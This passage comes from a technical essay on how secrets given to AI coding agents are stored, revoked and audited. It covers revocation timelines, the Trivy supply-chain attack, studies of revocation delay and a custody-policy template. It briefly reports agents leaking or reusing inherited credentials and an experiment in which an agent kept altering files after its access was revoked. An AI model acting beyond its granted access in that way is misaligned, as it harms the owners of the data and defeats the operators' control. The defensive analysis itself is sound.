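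GitHub tokens are easier to rotate because one account can have several at once. The shop can create a second token, switch the broker to it, and delete the first when its hash no longer appears in new audit log entries.

### Emergency revocation

If an intruder may have the password, the shop should revoke it first and replace it afterwards:

```
ALTER ROLE migrator_a NOLOGIN;

SELECT pid, client_addr, backend_start, query
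  FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'migrator_a';

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
  FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'migrator_a';
```

The first command blocks new logins but does not close existing sessions. The second lists those sessions and their network addresses for the investigator, and the third closes the sessions. If the shop closed the sessions first, the intruder could log in again.

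Revoking a credential before replacing it causes an outage that lasts until every legitimate program has the new one. For the migration account this matters little, since migrations can wait. But suppose the shop's website used the same account and took 300 orders an hour. If the replacement took 20 minutes, the shop would lose about 100 orders. If the shop left the old password working during those 20 minutes, an intruder making five requests a second could make 6,000. If the website and the migrations have separate accounts, the shop can revoke the migration password immediately without losing orders.

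When the website's own database password leaks, the shop can limit where it works while preparing the replacement. PostgreSQL can restrict an account to certain network addresses, so the shop could accept logins to that account only from the web servers and close its sessions from anywhere else. This should keep the intruder out in the meantime, unless the intruder is on one of those servers.

The new password must not pass through the place where the old one leaked. If the developer creates it on the compromised laptop, or pastes it into the agent's chat to test the connection, the intruder may get it by the same route within minutes. The shop should create it on a clean machine and send it directly to the broker.

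The order also matters when several credentials have leaked, because one may give access to another. Suppose the shop's build system on GitHub can read the database password, and the stolen GitHub token permits changes to the build scripts. If the shop replaces the database password first, the intruder can use the token to change a script so that it prints the new password. The shop has to revoke the GitHub token before it stores any new secret on GitHub.

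### The Trivy attacks

Trivy is an open-source security scanner that many teams run in their automated builds. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in its GitHub build configuration and stole a token with extensive permissions. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the team disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials. The team later found that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers still had working credentials.

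On 19 March the attackers used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a popular component that runs Trivy in GitHub builds. Builds that used those labels then ran code that stole secrets before running the normal scan, so the output looked as expected. The files the code looked for included `.pgpass`, where PostgreSQL's client programs can keep passwords.

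Aqua Security reports that it contained the attack in about three hours, but it lists that component as potentially compromised until the next morning, about 12 hours after the attack began. The attackers regained access after the second clean-up too, and on 22 March they published two more malicious Trivy images and made internal Aqua repositories public.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database with text from GitHub, adds a possible explanation for the attack on 19 March. The first rotation took a few days and didn't revoke all the credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the replacements for the others. The entry presents the theft only as a possibility. Aqua's simpler explanation, that some old credentials were never revoked, would also account for the attack.

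Both explanations support revoking everything the intruder might hold before distributing replacements. For Trivy, this would probably have meant pausing releases for a while. That would have disrupted a project with many users, but the alternative was that those users had to replace every secret their affected builds could reach.

### Why revocation takes effect late

Some access may continue even after the shop revokes the right credential, partly because a service can often check a token without contacting the issuer. The migration token described earlier contains its own limits and expiry time, and the deployment service needs only the issuer's public key to verify it. If the shop cancels the token at 14:20 but it expires at 15:00, the deployment service will accept it for another 40 minutes. Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that a token checked purely offline is extremely hard, or even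 impossible, to revoke.

A service that checks credentials with the issuer may cache the result to reduce traffic. If it caches an approval for five minutes, it may accept a credential for up to five minutes after the issuer revokes it.

A thief with a refresh token can get a new access token after the shop revokes the old one. Access tokens already issued may also keep working until they expire, even if the shop revokes the refresh token. The shop therefore has to end the whole grant and then check whether each service rejects the old tokens.

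If the main agent delegated work before the shop revoked its token, a helper agent may still hold a token of its own. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a helper can keep working after the main agent changes plan, and that a cached result can outlast the permission used to get it. Subramanian and Sengupta's design covers the helper by having each service follow the chain of grants back to the user and refuse the helper if the user has revoked the main agent's permission.

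Some work can continue after revocation because it no longer depends on the credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has already placed a job in a queue. The controller gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. A worker on another machine then takes the job from the queue and completes it. All three observations were correct, but none of them covered the queue. At the shop, the deployment service could likewise still run a migration that it accepted at 14:19 and scheduled for the night.

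Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at the last point where a service can still refuse a scheduled job. There, the service checks whether the authority behind the job still exists. In their simulated tests, three runs without the barrier let a scheduled job take effect after the shutdown began, including one in which the system had already withdrawn the job's authority. Four runs with the barrier rejected the late job, including one after a restart. These tests check the correctness of Zhu and Wang's own software and don't measure how often real queues cause the problem.

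The barrier must not stop work that another valid permission supports. Suppose two developers share a helper agent and the company withdraws one developer's access. Shutting down the helper would interrupt the other developer's task, but leaving it running might let it continue the first developer's work. Zhu and Wang therefore record which permission each job depends on. The helper can continue a job only if a remaining permission covers it.

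Their system also has a separate result, "indeterminate", for when it can't tell whether access has ended. It returns this result if a service doesn't reply, however long it has waited. An organization that treated a timeout as success could report that access had ended while an intruder still had it.

### Four ways to shorten the delay

| Method | How access ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online check | The service asks the issuer about the token on each request | Adds delay, and the service must refuse requests or take a risk if the issuer is unreachable |
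| Short expiry | The token stops working by itself | A thief can use it until then |
| Pushed security event | The issuer notifies services as soon as it revokes | The message may not reach every place that makes decisions |
| Grouped lease | The secrets manager withdraws every credential it issued for a job | It must be able to reach each service, and copies of lasting passwords aren't covered |

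A lease is the secrets manager's record of a temporary credential and the job it belongs to. If run 4821 received a database account and a cloud key, the shop can end the run's lease and the manager will delete both, so the investigator doesn't have to remember what the run received. But the manager has to log in to PostgreSQL to delete the database account. If it can't connect, it has to keep trying, and the lease isn't finished until the account is deleted.

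Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay added by an online check is acceptable in most cases. That seems right for a migration, which takes seconds or longer anyway. The delay is harder to justify for a service that answers thousands of small requests a second, unless the service checks only the dangerous ones.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares several methods in a simulation. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, assumes an agent that makes 100 requests in each unit of simulated time and counts those it makes after revocation:

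| Method in the simulation | Unauthorised requests |
|---|---|
| Time limit of 60 units | 6,000 |
| Check when the agent uses the credential | 2,400 |
| Pushed invalidation that takes 5 units to arrive | 500 |
| Renewed approval after every 50 requests | 50 |

Most of these results follow directly from the inputs. The time limit gives 100 × 60, the pushed message gives 100 × 5, and the last method can't exceed the chosen limit of 50. The figure for checking on use corresponds to 24 units because Parakhin's model includes a delay before the check discovers the revocation. A service that checked with the issuer on every request would do much better. The simulation still illustrates how a delay nobody would notice with a human user can matter a lot with a fast agent.

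It also assumes that the pushed message arrives. If it doesn't, the figure of 500 no longer applies, and the agent can continue until something else stops it. A short expiry is a good backup for pushed events because it works even when every message is lost.

### A revocation that was stored but not enforced

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when such a message gets most of the way. They divide a revocation into six stages, which they number C0 to C5:

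1. **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
2. **C1:** the sender queues a signed message about it.
3. **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the message.
4. **C3:** the receiver verifies the message and stores it.
5. **C4:** every gateway, meaning each program that checks an agent's calls before passing them on, starts refusing the credential and confirms this.
6. **C5:** no forbidden call takes effect during a fixed observation period.

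An administrator's screen might reasonably display "delivered" after the third or fourth stage, but Liu and colleagues show why this doesn't prove that access has ended. Two systems can have identical records up to C3, yet in one every gateway refuses the next call, while in the other a gateway that never received the revocation lets the call through. Anyone who sees only the first four stages has to give the same answer for both systems, so a report of success would be wrong for the second.

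Their main experiment created the second situation on purpose. It used 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways in front of a file service and a PostgreSQL database. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. In every round, the researchers ended a session in Keycloak, then sent 225 calls with the revoked authority. Each call would write a file or add a database row if a gateway let it through.

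In the normal condition, the gateways refused all 225 calls. For the fault condition, the researchers added a network rule on the second receiver that blocked only its messages to its own four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation. Its gateways, which had not received the revocation, let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. The first receiver's gateways refused the other 113. When the researchers removed the block, the gateways again refused every call.

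The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separately built copy of the system, because the layout determined the number in advance. Half the gateways belonged to the blocked receiver, and they handled 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%. The figure therefore isn't a failure rate. The researchers caused the fault themselves, and the experiment doesn't indicate how often such faults occur in real systems. It does establish that a receiver can correctly report a revocation as stored while old permissions still work behind it.

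In another test, a receiver that fetched revocations from Keycloak got them without trouble. But fetching didn't automatically work as a backup for pushed messages, because once a receiver had acknowledged a pushed message, Keycloak treated it as delivered and no longer kept it for collection. Fetching helps as a backup only if the sender keeps the message until the gateways have confirmed that they are enforcing the revocation.

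Liu and colleagues also tried a live agent, which chose its own calls as it went. They took an existing benchmark agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small and by now old model, and gave it ten tasks involving files and databases. After its first tool call, they ended its session in Keycloak:

| | Revocation enforced | Revocation stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
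| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or data | 0 | 145 |

The numbers of calls in the two columns aren't comparable, because an agent whose calls are refused tends to stop soon, while one whose calls succeed continues with its task. The 145 changes came from 16 of the 20 runs. Here too the fault was deliberate, and the agent was poor at its work, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs. The test therefore shows that an ordinary agent will go on making changes if nothing stops it, but gives little evidence of how much damage a capable one would do.

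The researchers built a monitor that reports a revocation as complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and every expected call during the observation period has failed. They compared it with simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Counting a revocation as complete once it was stored gave the wrong result in the other seven cases, and counting it as complete once the gateways had confirmed it gave the wrong result in five. The monitor made no mistakes, but the researchers wrote the cases themselves and don't claim this as an independent test. The monitor also can't cover a gateway that nobody listed.

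After revoking the password, the shop can run this check by trying a harmless query with the old credential at every address where the database accepts connections, and again through the broker. If any query succeeds, the revocation isn't finished, whatever the status page shows.

### Leaked secrets that still work years later

Many owners don't revoke leaked secrets even years later. GitGuardian retested a set of secrets from public GitHub repositories that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. A chart on GitGuardian's page for the report appears to put the share at 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. These are different groups of secrets, but the small differences between them suggest that owners who don't revoke a secret in the first year seldom do so later.

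The 64% is a share of the secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them, not of all leaked secrets. It also leaves out secrets that GitGuardian can't test, such as a password for a database on a private network. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets have inherently low impact, for example because they open only a test system.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for this problem, blames the difficulty of replacing credentials. It says teams copy a credential into build settings, container images and several repositories, then leave it alone because they fear breaking something. The retest shows only that the secrets still work, not why. Some owners may not know or care. In a study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked private keys, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates that depended on those keys stopped being valid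 only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them. In such cases, it helps if the issuer can revoke a credential without waiting for the owner.

Removing the secret from the code doesn't help much, because Git keeps earlier versions of every file. In Hush's study of MCP configuration files, researchers checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 files that contained credentials, according to Help Net Security. In 243 cases, someone had removed a secret from the current file, but anyone could still read it in an earlier version. Some of those developers may also have revoked the secret.

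A team can rewrite its repository's history to remove the old versions, but it can't change other people's copies. These include forks, which are separate copies under other accounts that don't automatically receive changes to the original. After Chen and colleagues reported the credentials they had found in agent skills, developers removed many of them from the original repositories. (The paper gives the number of cleaned repositories as 107 in one place, but elsewhere reports that developers fixed 91.6% of such cases, which would be about 98.) The removed credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. Chen and colleagues describe them as still active, but report no test of whether the services accepted them.

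If the shop's password appears in a public commit, the shop should revoke it before doing anything about the file. Rewriting the repository's history can take hours of coordination, and a copied password still works during that time. Once the password is revoked, the copy in the old commit no longer gives anyone access.

### A timeline for the database password

Suppose an intruder copies the old session log at 09:00 on 15 March. The log contains the decoy and the real password for `migrator_a`, which the shop still uses and which has no expiry date. The shop also has a replica, a read-only copy of the database for reports, which it deliberately keeps ten minutes behind the main server.

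| Time | Event | Stage that ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The intruder copies the log | | |
| 13:10 | The intruder tries the decoy, which sets off the alarm | Detection | 4 h 10 min |
| 13:25 | The developer finds the real password in the log and decides to revoke it | Decision | 15 min |
| 13:31 | The main server refuses new logins, and the shop closes open sessions | Revocation | 6 min |
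| 13:43 | The replica has applied the change, and the shop has closed sessions and tested the old password there | Propagation | 12 min |

The exposure lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes. If the shop had stopped at 13:31, the intruder could still have logged in to the replica during the next ten minutes and read customer addresses. A session opened in that time could have lasted much longer, because closing sessions on the main server doesn't affect the replica.

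Exposure ends either when the credential expires or when the shop completes the revocation, whichever comes first:

```
end of exposure = min(expiry,
                      detection + decision + revocation + propagation)
```

Here the second line is the time at which the last of the four stages ends. For the first line to hold, the service must also close sessions at expiry, which PostgreSQL doesn't do by itself. With that assumption, the same theft has quite different results:

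| Situation | End of exposure | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry, as above | 13:43 | 4 h 43 min |
| Password expires at 18:00 | 13:43 | 4 h 43 min |
| Password expires at 12:00 | 12:00 | 3 h |
| No decoy, and nobody knows the log contains the password | Scheduled change on 1 April at 09:00 | 17 days |

In the first case, detection takes up almost nine-tenths of the time. Halving the revocation time would save three minutes. The 12:00 expiry saves much more, because it ends access before anyone notices the theft. However, too few credentials expire by default. In Hush's study, 80% of the MCP credentials with a defined expiry policy didn't.

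The last case shows the harm of undisclosed custody of a password. Even learning that the log was stolen wouldn't lead anyone to revoke the password, so the later stages never begin.

Ending access doesn't undo what the intruder did with it. The migration account belongs to the role that owns the tables, so the intruder could have allowed another database account to read the orders table. That permission would remain after the password change. Before creating new credentials for the agent, the shop should compare the database's accounts and permissions with a copy from before 09:00, and remove anything it can't explain.

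## What a written custody policy must state

Most of the delay on 15 March came before anyone at the shop knew that the session log contained a working password. A custody policy records such facts in advance. For each secret, the policy states who can read it, how to find out who used it, and who can revoke it. The agent tool's maker can publish the details that depend on its software, and the customer adds those that depend on its own accounts and staff.

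### The entries

| Entry | What it must state | An answer too vague to check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret held | Each class of secret, such as database passwords or code-host tokens | "Credentials you provide" |
| Owner and purpose | A named person or role, and the task | "The engineering team" |
| Copies | Every file, log, cache, backup and company that may receive one | "Stored securely" |
| Who can decrypt | The programs and people able to get the plaintext | "Encrypted at rest" |
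| Permitted uses | The service, the actions and the resources | "As needed to provide the service" |
| Lifetime | The expiry time, and what happens to open sessions | "Short-lived" |
| Events recorded | Reads, uses, refusals and revocations, and which log has them | "We log access" |
| Retention | How long each log lasts | "As long as necessary" |
| Who can revoke | At least two people or roles, and the steps they take | "Contact support" |
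| Time to revoke | The longest time from the decision until the old credential fails everywhere | "Promptly" |
| Deletion | When each copy disappears, including backups | "On request" |
| Breach notice | Who hears, how soon, and which credentials the notice will name | "As required by law" |

The answers in the last column may all be true, but they are too vague for a customer to disprove by testing. For instance, "encrypted at rest" is true of a store whether only one program can decrypt it or every process on the laptop can.

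The policy's retention entry covers records about a secret, and its deletion entry covers the secret itself. A transcript that contains a password falls under both entries, and the shorter period should apply.

Kenney and colleagues recommend a similar inventory that lists each connection's owner, environment, provider, authentication type, data classification, scopes, expiry and rotation path. Data classification is worth adding to the purpose entry, because a token for a public repository needs less care than one for customer records. But their inventory has no entry for stray copies, which were the problem with Claude Code's settings file. A maker could cover that case in one sentence: "If you approve a command permanently, we save its full text, including any password, in `.claude/settings.local.json`."

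### The shop's completed policy

The shop has now moved its migrations to the deployment service, and its agent reaches GitHub through a broker.

| Entry | Database account | GitHub token |
|---|---|---|
| Secret held | Password of a temporary PostgreSQL account, one for each migration | Access token of the agent's own GitHub account |
| Owner and purpose | Head of operations; runs one approved script | Lead developer; pushes a branch and opens a pull request |
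| Copies | The deployment service's memory; PostgreSQL keeps a derived value for checking logins | The secrets manager, its backups and the broker's memory |
| Who can decrypt | The deployment service and its two administrators | The broker and its two administrators |
| Permitted uses | Scripts that a colleague has approved, on the `shop` database | New branches and pull requests in `shop/web` |
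| Lifetime | One hour at most; the service closes the session and deletes the account when the script ends | 30 days |
| Events recorded | Creation, login, script, result, refusals and deletion | Reads, requests, results, refusals and revocation |
| Retention | Audit records for three years; agent transcripts for 30 days | The same |
| Who can revoke | Head of operations or the developer on call | Lead developer or the developer on call |
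| Time to revoke | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Deletion | When the migration ends | From the secrets manager on revocation; from backups within 35 days |
| Breach notice | To the owner within 24 hours of discovery | The same |

In March the shop took 18 minutes from the decision to revoke until its last test, and the replica's deliberate lag accounted for ten of them. The 30-minute figure leaves some room for a slower revocation. The shop could keep a five-minute promise only by closing the replica to logins.

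Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* sets out the principle that an agent should get a credential made for its task, which expires when the task ends. The database account comes close to this, but the GitHub token falls short. A person has to create this kind of token by hand, so making a new one for every pull request would be tedious. Switching to the one-hour tokens that GitHub can issue to a registered app would be a good next step, but the private key used to request them would then need its own column.

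The deployment service's administrative login needs a column too, although a policy that covered only the agent's credentials would miss it.

AWS also advises customers to give agents their own identities, as the shop has done on GitHub. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that an agent running under a local user's account can impersonate that user.

The shop keeps audit records for three years because a theft may be discovered late, but it deletes the riskier transcripts after 30 days. The 24-hour notice matters mostly for the GitHub token, since a stolen database password will usually expire before any notice arrives. The first notice needs to include only the affected store and dates, which a breached company can often determine before it knows what the intruder took.

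### Who can honour each entry

The PocketOS case involved a toolmaker (Cursor), a customer, an issuer (Railway) and a model provider (Anthropic), each of which could have kept some promises that the others couldn't.

| Party | What only this party can do |
|---|---|
| Agent tool's maker | List every place its software writes a copy; delete copies from its own servers |
| Customer | Name the owner and purpose; choose the permitted uses; decide who may revoke |
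| Service that issued the credential | Enforce the expiry; make every copy stop working; record logins from any machine |
| Model provider | Delete a secret from the prompts it has kept; give notice if someone breaches them |

The shop runs its own PostgreSQL server and issues the database account it uses, so it can promise that the old password will fail within 30 minutes. For the GitHub token, it can promise only that somebody will delete it and test it within ten minutes, because GitHub determines when the deletion takes effect.

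If one company makes both the tool and the model, its policy should still list the copies on the customer's laptop separately from those on the company's servers. A customer who reads a single "deletion" entry may assume it covers both.

Surapani and colleagues divide authority among five layers: the user, the deployer, the main agent, any helper agents, and the service at the end of the chain. The deployer provisions credentials and takes operational responsibility. This division works well for deciding who may authorise an action, but it has no layer for the tool's maker or the model provider. A custody policy based on it would leave the deployer answerable for files it didn't know about and logs it can't open.

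An outside MCP server adds a fifth party. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) notes that MCP has not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the services behind it, and that many servers use custom arrangements. Two servers that both open pull requests may therefore store their GitHub tokens differently, so the shop needs a copies entry from each operator. South also recommends that operators be able to revoke agent credentials promptly, but a customer needs a specific time limit for revocation.

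### Acceptance tests

The shop can run these tests on a staging system, with test credentials of the same kinds as the real ones.

| Test | What the shop does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secret | Puts a marked test password in `.env`, lets the agent work, then searches every file and log | The marker appears only in places that the policy lists |
| Forbidden destination | Asks the broker to send a GitHub request to a server that the shop controls | The broker refuses and records the refusal, and nothing reaches the server |
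| Stopped log | Disconnects the broker's and deployment service's logs, then asks for a pull request and a migration | Neither GitHub nor PostgreSQL records any activity, and the owner gets an alert |
| Revocation during a task | Starts a ten-minute migration and revokes its account after two minutes | The session ends, and the old password fails on the main server and the replica within 30 minutes |
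| Departing employee | Disables a test employee's company login while an agent is working for that person | The agent stops, and every credential that the employee created or could read fails within the promised time |

The planted password should consist of ordinary words, which secret scanners tend to miss. The agent should run one command that fails and prints its settings, and another that the developer approves permanently, since both kinds have left copies of secrets before. The search should cover the home directory, the project folder, the gateway, the log collector and a restored backup, and should also look for the password in base64 and hexadecimal. Before trusting an empty result, the shop should put the password in a known file and check that the search finds it.

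The second test needs a similar check. Kenney and colleagues paired their forbidden requests with one that had to succeed. The shop can do the same by opening an ordinary pull request just before and just after the forbidden request.

The migration in the revocation test can run a statement that only waits. The shop should repeat the test with a helper agent running and another job in the queue, since either could still run after the main agent loses its permission.

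The employee test often fails because disabling a person's company login doesn't change the passwords they have read and may not revoke tokens they created at outside services. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) reports that more than half of organisations have no formal process for withdrawing credentials and accounts used by software. The same risk arises when a company drops a supplier, so the shop should run a version of this test whenever it stops using an agent tool.

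A pass applies only to the version the shop tested, since a tool's storage can change between releases, as NemoClaw's did. The shop should repeat at least the planted-secret test after each major update.

Customers can't test some of the policy's entries themselves. Kenney and colleagues list storage, deletion, the completeness of the audit log and the promised rotation times among the properties they didn't verify in their own employer's product. For these entries, a customer needs an independent auditor's report or a commitment in the contract, and the policy should mark each entry as untested until the customer has one.

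### Official guidance on agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its rankings of security risks, publishes three relevant lists. All of them are advice.

The third entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), identity and privilege abuse, covers cases in which leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds that agents may unintentionally reuse or leak credentials they have inherited, which fits the PocketOS case. However, the OWASP list puts the GitHub MCP attack under supply-chain vulnerabilities. A team that used the list's entries as headings might then inspect its MCP server and overlook the token that covered every repository.

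OWASP's list for MCP, which is still in beta, ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first and specifically mentions secrets in model memory and protocol logs. In another entry, OWASP recommends keeping detailed, unalterable records of tool calls. The list comes closest to the policy's entries on copies and recorded events, but its descriptions set no retention period or revocation deadline.

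OWASP's third list covers non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses. The top risk is failing to remove identities that nobody needs any more. *OWASP 非人間アイデンティティ Top 10 2025 日本語版*, coky-t's Japanese translation, lists the other risks, including long-lived secrets, reuse of one identity, and people using an identity meant for software. That last risk would undermine the shop's audit records if the developer used the agent's GitHub account.

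NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys and make their logs tamper-proof. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments. The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which would again be advice. The initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

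### Binding rules

A shop that wants to know what it must do has to look mostly at older rules that don't mention coding agents.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires on custody |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls | US federal agencies, and companies whose contracts demand it | Controls on audit records, failed logging and departing staff |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard | Businesses that handle card data, through their contracts | Limits on passwords in scripts and settings files; 12 months of audit logs |
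| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data within its reach | Notice of personal-data breaches |
| MCP specification | Developers who claim to conform to it | Secure token storage; tokens accepted only by the intended server |

NIST SP 800-53 covers more of the policy than any of the OWASP lists, but it leaves the organisation to set many of the values. For example, the organisation chooses how long it must keep audit records and how quickly it must disable a departing employee's access. A custody policy is a good place to state these values. NIST's key management guidance, SP 800-57, recommends how long cryptographic keys should stay in use and how to plan for their compromise. It applies more directly to the secrets manager's master key than to a PostgreSQL password.

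If the shop's database holds card data, PCI DSS probably prohibited keeping the connection string in `.env`. The standard forbids hard-coding a system account's password in a settings file if a person could log in with that account. The shop's three years of audit records would meet the standard's 12-month minimum.

The GDPR requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data to the customer without undue delay. A stolen database password may fall outside this duty if nobody has used it to access personal data. The customer would want to hear about the theft before anyone uses the password, so its contract needs a breach-notice clause that covers stolen credentials.

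The MCP specification uses mandatory language, but no regulator enforces it, and a server can omit authorization altogether. NIST notes that the specification warns against using elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information, to collect sensitive data. That warning should make servers less likely to ask the shop's developer for the database password.

Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a security vendor's guide, lists other frameworks that relate to agents or credentials, including the EU AI Act, the EU's DORA rules for financial firms, and SOC 2. A SOC 2 audit is voluntary unless a customer requires it, and the AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which the shop's coding agent would not normally be.

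None of these documents appears to require a tool's maker to publish every place its software may copy a customer's secret. The closest requirement is an SP 800-53 control on documenting where chosen information is stored, but it applies to the organisation running the system. None of the documents appears to set a maximum time for proving that a revoked credential no longer works, or to require notice when a tool saves a secret the user didn't ask it to keep.

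### The cost for a small team

A two-person company may reasonably object that it has no head of operations, no secrets manager and no time for twelve entries. It can start with six lines for each production secret:

```
Secret:       GitHub token of shop-migration-agent
Owner:        lead developer
Stored in:    secrets manager and its backups
Expires:      2 January 2027
To revoke:    delete it in the agent's GitHub settings
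Last tested:  3 December 2026
```

The team should also give the agent separate accounts, turn on the service's own log, and run the planted-secret and revocation tests twice a year. It can leave out hash chains, hardware keys and a separate broker for each service until it has more to protect. The tool's maker has to supply the list of copies to customers of every size, and it can write one list for all of them.

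Writing the six lines takes minutes. Most of the work is finding the secrets, and it grows with the number of credentials and places each one is stored. Okta's *Threat Research* calls the build-up of shared secrets that nobody replaces "identity debt" and reports that agents are accelerating it. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in the problem, but the metaphor is fair. A team can do this work in an afternoon when it has two production secrets, but may never finish if it waits until it has two hundred.

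If nobody can complete the "To revoke" line for a secret, that is useful to know before an agent gets it.

### Policies that nobody follows

The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. A customer who trusts the policy may then be worse off than one who expected nothing. Even an honest policy can go out of date, as NVIDIA's page on NemoClaw's storage did.

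If the policy gives the tool's version, the date of the last test and the result, a customer can see which statements have some evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the planted marker in a file the policy doesn't list has shown that the policy's list of copies is wrong, whereas a promise to store secrets "securely" is too vague to disprove this way.

A specific public statement can also have legal weight. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies over false claims about their security, and a customer can write the policy into its contract. A maker may therefore have to keep its promise even if it was free to ignore the guidance. This gives cautious companies a reason to publish less, but customers can counter it by treating a missing entry as a bad answer when they choose a tool.

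None of this helps much if a company lies about something customers can't test, such as whether it deleted a secret from its backups. The best protection in that case is to keep the secret from reaching the company.

### When an agent should have no production secret

Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions. Three bear directly on this decision: how trustworthy the agent's input is, how sensitive the data within its reach is, and what actions it can take. They observe that more flexibility generally brings more risk. A coding agent that reads public bug reports, can open any file and runs arbitrary commands is at the most flexible level on all three.

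A workable rule is that an agent should have no production secret, and no way to use one through a broker, unless all of these conditions hold:

1. Something outside the model limits each use to what the task needs.
2. The team can undo the worst thing the credential permits, or a person approves that action each time.
3. The team has revoked a credential of this kind in a test, and it stopped working on time.

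An agent that reads text outsiders can write should never be able to read the secret itself, even when all three conditions hold. Read-only access to production isn't automatically safe, because disclosing customer records counts as an action nobody can undo.

PocketOS's agent had an account-wide token and no approval step, so it failed the first two conditions. The rule applies whether or not there is an attacker, because the PocketOS case had none.

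The shop's migration passes because the deployment service runs only approved scripts, a colleague reads each script, and the shop has tested revocation. An agent that sorts public bug reports gets no production secret because none of its tasks require one. An agent that is still debugging the migration script doesn't get one either, since it can work on a test copy of the database with invented customers.

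Denying agents production access slows emergency repairs. If the website fails at three in the morning, the agent can read the code and suggest a repair, but someone has to wake up and apply it. A team that finds this too slow can define a few safe actions in advance, such as restarting a server or restoring the previous version of the site, and let the agent trigger them through a broker.
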